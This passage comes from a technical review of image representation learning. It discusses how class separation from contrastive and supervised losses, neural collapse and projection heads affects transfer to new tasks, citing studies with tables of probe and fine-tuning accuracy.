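Most of these failures limit which classes become separable and by how much, but they don't contradict the claim that training helps. SimCLR's 49.3% on 10,000 species is poor compared with supervised training, but an untrained ResNet-50 scored only 1.4% on ImageNet's thousand classes. Erasing colour affects only classes that depend on it, and we can often predict this effect from the alterations. Same-class negatives and unbalanced batches lowered SimCLR's score by around ten points in the experiments above, a small part of what training adds.

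A more serious problem is that one feature can crowd out another. The small digit remained in the images after the alterations, and a supervised network recognised it almost perfectly, yet SimCLR raised probe accuracy by less than four points over an untrained network. This refutes the claim that minimising a contrastive loss makes classes more separable whatever the images contain. For ordinary photographs, the claim holds only if the alterations disrupt the easier features and leave the class recognisable. The experiments on crowding out used ResNets and smaller convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or smaller collections, so they do not establish how strong the effect is in encoders trained on billions of images.

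## Whether more class separation makes features more useful

People care about separable classes mainly because they want to reuse an encoder on new tasks. However, supervised training can cluster the examples of each training class so tightly that the features become less useful for other classes.

### The trade-off among supervised losses

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's labels. One was ordinary cross-entropy. The alternatives included label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a little of the target probability, a penalty on large class scores, cosine softmax, which scores each class by cosine similarity, and squared error. They trained eight networks with each loss and measured class separation with the index

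$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average between any two images. The index is 0 if images of the same class are no closer to each other than random pairs of images are, and 1 if the features of all images in each class point in the same direction. Like CDNV, it measures compactness. If all class means were equally far apart, an index of 0.35 would correspond to a CDNV of about 0.93, and an index of 0.85 to about 0.09.

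The table shows five of the nine losses. The probe columns give linear-probe accuracy on other datasets, and the last column gives average accuracy on eight datasets after fine-tuning the whole network.

| Loss | Separation index | ImageNet (%) | Food, probe (%) | Car models, probe (%) | Pet breeds, probe (%) | Fine-tuned average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
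| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

All eight alternative losses separated ImageNet's classes more than cross-entropy did, and all except squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But the more a loss separated those classes, the worse its features tended to do on the eight other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between the index and average probe accuracy on those datasets was −0.93. Classifying by a vote among nearest neighbours instead of with a probe gave similar results.

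The losses differ in more than class separation, so the best evidence comes from changing only the temperature of cosine softmax. At a higher temperature, the same difference in cosine similarity produces a smaller difference in class probability, so the network has to align each image's features more closely with its class to give that class a high probability. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but the separation index rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

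Higher accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require more class separation. With cross-entropy training, stronger image augmentation raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% and barely changed the separation index. Training with squared error gave by far the highest index but only slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy.

Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between the losses. On car models, cross-entropy led cosine softmax by almost 24 points with a probe, but both reached 91.3% after fine-tuning. The main exception was a scene dataset, where cross-entropy still led by 6.5 points. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that the loss affected the features consistently only in the last third of the network. Those late layers also change a lot during fine-tuning, so class separation in the final features matters much less to someone who plans to retrain the whole network.

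### What shrinking a class can discard

CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, which covers 90 of ImageNet's classes. Training on the label "dog" does not require a network to distinguish a spaniel from a bulldog, and a loss that favours compact classes encourages it to make their features the same. If the network does so, its features contain less information for classifying breeds in a later task.

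Compactness alone doesn't remove this information, since rescaling features doesn't change the best achievable linear accuracy. Suppose the average features of two breeds lie 2 apart, and each breed has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them. If the features are Gaussian and the centres are known, the nearest-centre rule misclassifies about 2.3% of the dogs. If training shrinks everything fivefold, the class "dog" becomes far more compact, but the error stays at 2.3%. If the distance between the averages shrinks fivefold, to 0.4, but the standard deviation falls only to 0.4, the error rises to 31%. The later task therefore gets harder when the difference between breeds shrinks more than the rest of the variation.

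Kornblith and colleagues tuned their probes separately for each dataset, so a simple change of scale is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy from 60.3% to 15.3% on car models. The features had probably lost much of the information that distinguishes the cars, at least in a form a linear classifier can use.

Slightly more separation than cross-entropy produced gave slightly better results on the pet breeds, where the old and new classes overlap. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, while none of the car models is. Kornblith and colleagues also refitted a classifier for ImageNet's thousand classes on frozen features, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. The cross-entropy features did worst, and the more separated features did substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues describe the separated features as "overfit" to the pretraining classes rather than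 to the pretraining images.

### Comparing contrastive and cross-entropy features

Kornblith and colleagues limit their conclusions to supervised classification. Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to contrastive training in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with cross-entropy, with MoCo v2's label-free loss, with the supervised contrastive loss, and with two combinations of these losses. They then fitted linear probes on 12 datasets, including crop diseases, satellite photographs, chest X-rays and handwritten characters.

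The distances in the table are average cosine distances between ImageNet validation images. The separation index is calculated from these distances, using the fact that with a thousand classes, almost every random pair of images comes from different classes.

| Training | Distance within classes | Distance between classes | Separation index | Probe, 12 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 75.7 |
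| Label-free contrastive | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 79.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 80.9 |
| Cross-entropy + label-free | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 80.2 |
| Supervised contrastive + label-free | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 81.3 |

Label-free contrastive training separated ImageNet's classes least. A classifier using its features was ten points less accurate than the cross-entropy network on ImageNet, but four points more accurate on average across the 12 other datasets. These two rows fit Islam and colleagues' argument that variation within classes helps features transfer.

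The other rows fit less well. Islam and colleagues call it surprising that the supervised contrastive loss left so much variation within classes, since nothing in that loss encourages it. They also expected adding the label-free loss to cross-entropy to increase the variation, but it fell from 0.32 to 0.28. They suggest that their distances may not properly capture how the features are arranged.

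The projection head is another possible explanation. Both contrastive losses act on the output of a head, so they can make classes compact there while the features before it stay spread out. Cross-entropy acts on the features through a single linear layer, including when Islam and colleagues combined it with the label-free loss. The two networks trained with cross-entropy have within-class distances of about 0.3, and the other three have distances of about 0.5. Training a cross-entropy network with a head and measuring the features before it would test this explanation.

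The separation index doesn't predict transfer across these five methods. Cross-entropy combined with the label-free loss has the highest index, yet its probes beat those of cross-entropy alone by 4.5 points. The label-free loss probably kept information in the features that cross-entropy alone would have dropped, without making the classes less compact.

MoCo's stronger alterations don't explain the contrastive advantage, since giving them to the cross-entropy network raised its average by only 0.2 points. But a publicly available cross-entropy ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe scored 77.1%, which cuts the label-free network's lead by over a third. After fine-tuning on the full datasets, all five methods scored between 88.1% and 88.6%.

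### Class collapse under the supervised contrastive loss

The supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum at neural collapse. Adding some of the label-free loss prevents this by pushing images of the same class apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much is needed. They consider the mixture

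$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{con}}$$

for $C$ classes of $n$ images each, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the label-free loss. If the output has enough dimensions, every minimum belongs to a family of arrangements with one parameter, $\delta$. At $\delta=0$, each class is a single point. At $\delta=1$, all images are equally far apart, whatever their class. The variance that remains within each class is

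$$\mathrm{Var}=\delta^2\,\frac{C(n-1)}{Cn-1}$$

The total variance of these arrangements is always 1, so any variance that isn't within classes lies between the class means. With ten classes of 5,000 images each, the arrangement that minimizes the label-free loss alone has 99.98% of its variance within classes.

The best $\delta$ depends on $\alpha$ and the temperature $\tau$. With ten large classes, the classes avoid collapse only if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5, or above 0.80 at 0.9. At low temperatures, a much smaller share is enough. Images of other classes then have little effect on the balance within a class, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives approximately

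$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{n-1}{n}\,\tau\,\log\frac{\alpha(n-1)}{1-\alpha}$$

as long as $\alpha$ isn't close to 1. A negative result means that the class collapses, which happens when $\alpha$ is below $1/n$. In practice, $n$ is the number of images per class in a batch. At a temperature of 0.1 with equal weights on the two losses, the remaining variance is about 0.2 for 10 images per class and about 0.5 for 200, because each image has more classmates pushing it away. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 and 200 images per class in each batch, and the measured variance closely followed their theory.

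They then trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with different mixtures and fitted linear probes on 11 other datasets.

| Weight on the label-free loss | Variance within classes | Average, 11 datasets (%) | Dog breeds (%) | Food (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4 | 60.7 | 62.7 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1 | 46.2 | 62.0 |

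The equal mixture beat purely supervised training on ten of the 11 datasets, but by only about one point on average. Using no labels lowered scores by five points, mostly on datasets such as dog breeds. Nearly complete collapse therefore did much less harm than we might expect from the results of Kornblith and colleagues. This is probably partly because Lee and colleagues measured variance at the output of the projection head but applied the probes to the features before it, which can keep information that the head discards. Their theory predicts the variance at the head's output well, but a small variance there is only a rough guide to how useful the features are.

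### Keeping related groups in matching positions

Two encoders can separate the same groups perfectly and still differ in how well a classifier trained on some of those groups works on the others. Suppose an encoder maps each of two dog breeds, Brittanys and bulldogs, and two cat breeds, Persians and tabbies, to its own single point. We train a classifier to tell dogs from cats using only labeled Brittanys and Persians, then apply it to bulldogs and tabbies.

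If the four points are the corners of a square, with the dogs along the top and the cats along the bottom, the classifier's boundary is a horizontal line through the middle. The classifier gets the bulldogs and tabbies right even though it was trained without labels for either.

If the points are instead the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a plane can still separate the dogs from the cats. But the plane midway between Brittanys and Persians passes through the other two corners, so the classifier can only guess about bulldogs and tabbies. Neural collapse produces this same arrangement for four classes. It makes the breeds as distinct as possible, but loses the information that two of them are dogs.

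In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) give the property of the square the name "linear transferability". Using the graph of views from their 2021 paper, they prove conditions under which contrastive training produces it. The main condition is that bulldogs have more links to Brittanys than to Persians, and tabbies have more links to Persians than to Brittanys. These links can be rare. If at most 1% of any view's link weight leaves its own breed, the strict version of the theorem requires only 0.08% of the view's total link weight to go to the matching breed, provided that no more than an eighth as much goes to the wrong one.

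Their proof starts with an ideal case in which the dot product between the features of two views equals the weight of the link between them. The simplest classifier takes the difference between the average features of Brittanys and Persians. For groups of equal size, its score for a bulldog view $x$ is then

$$f(x)\cdot(\mu_{\text{Brittany}}-\mu_{\text{Persian}})\;\propto\; w(x,\text{Brittanys})-w(x,\text{Persians})$$

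where $w$ is the total link weight from $x$ to each group. The score is positive, meaning "dog", exactly when $x$ has more link weight to Brittanys.

Real encoders have too few outputs to reproduce every link, so the dot products are noisy. HaoChen and colleagues reduce the noise by multiplying the class averages by a power of the features' covariance matrix, which gives more weight to the directions in which features vary most. In the graph, this replaces single links with random walks of several steps, and a walk that starts at a bulldog is still more likely to end at a Brittany than at a Persian. Too many steps would make the groups hard to tell apart.

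The experiments used Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets built from ImageNet in which the labelled and test images show different kinds of the same broad classes. A ResNet-50 was pretrained on all the images without labels, then classifiers were fitted on the labelled kinds only.

| Accuracy on the unlabelled kinds (%) | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages | 67.4 | 62.3 |
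| Class averages, multiplied once by the covariance | 72.0 | 65.1 |

The probe was more accurate than the class averages on the labelled kinds, but much less accurate on the others. A fitted boundary can use any feature that separates the labelled kinds, including features that the other kinds don't share. The scores show that the features contained transferable structure that the probe did not use. HaoChen and colleagues compared classifiers on only one type of encoder, so their results don't show that contrastive training creates more of this structure than other objectives do.

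### When compact classes help

Research on few-shot learning, in which a classifier gets only a few labels per class, gives mixed evidence about the trade-off. Kornblith and colleagues cite a study by Goldblum and others that seems to contradict it, because a penalty that increased class separation improved few-shot accuracy. They also cite a study by Liu and others in which a change to cosine softmax reduced separation and improved accuracy.

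Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the pretraining classes from the classes of the new task. Compact new classes help a few-shot classifier because it can then estimate each class's centre well from a few images. Luthra and colleagues cite evidence that measures based on neural collapse, computed on the target dataset, predict how well pretrained models transfer. Kornblith and colleagues instead computed their index on the pretraining classes. Compact pretraining classes help if the new task has the same classes or classes that differ in similar ways, but hurt if it depends on differences that pretraining removed.

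Islam and colleagues' few-shot results are consistent with this distinction. They pretrained ResNet-18s on mini-ImageNet, then fitted classifiers with five labelled images per class for new mini-ImageNet classes and for the 12 other datasets.

| Accuracy with five labels per class (%) | New mini-ImageNet classes | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Label-free contrastive | 67.7 | 61.2 |
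| Supervised contrastive | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Cross-entropy + label-free | 76.1 | 63.7 |
| Supervised contrastive + label-free | 72.8 | 63.5 |

Cross-entropy was almost five points more accurate than label-free training on classes from the same collection, but about one point less accurate on other classes. Similarly, fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels improved clustering on datasets similar to ImageNet and harmed it on dissimilar ones. Combining cross-entropy with the label-free loss gave the highest accuracy on both groups of classes, so a model can do well on familiar kinds of image without doing worse on others.

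Pretraining on very large collections could make compact classes useful more often, because such collections are more likely to contain the classes used in later tasks. Kornblith and colleagues suggest this may explain why two studies of such collections found that stronger regularisation of the final layer helped on some few-shot tasks, though they say the idea needs further testing.

Compact classes can also help a system recognise an input that belongs to none of its classes, since an input outside every tight group is easier to notice. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes this benefit but notes that the same compression may remove the variety of features that new tasks need.

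An encoder can preserve the differences between dog breeds if it keeps dog features close together only along the direction that separates them from cat features, and spreads the breeds out in other directions.
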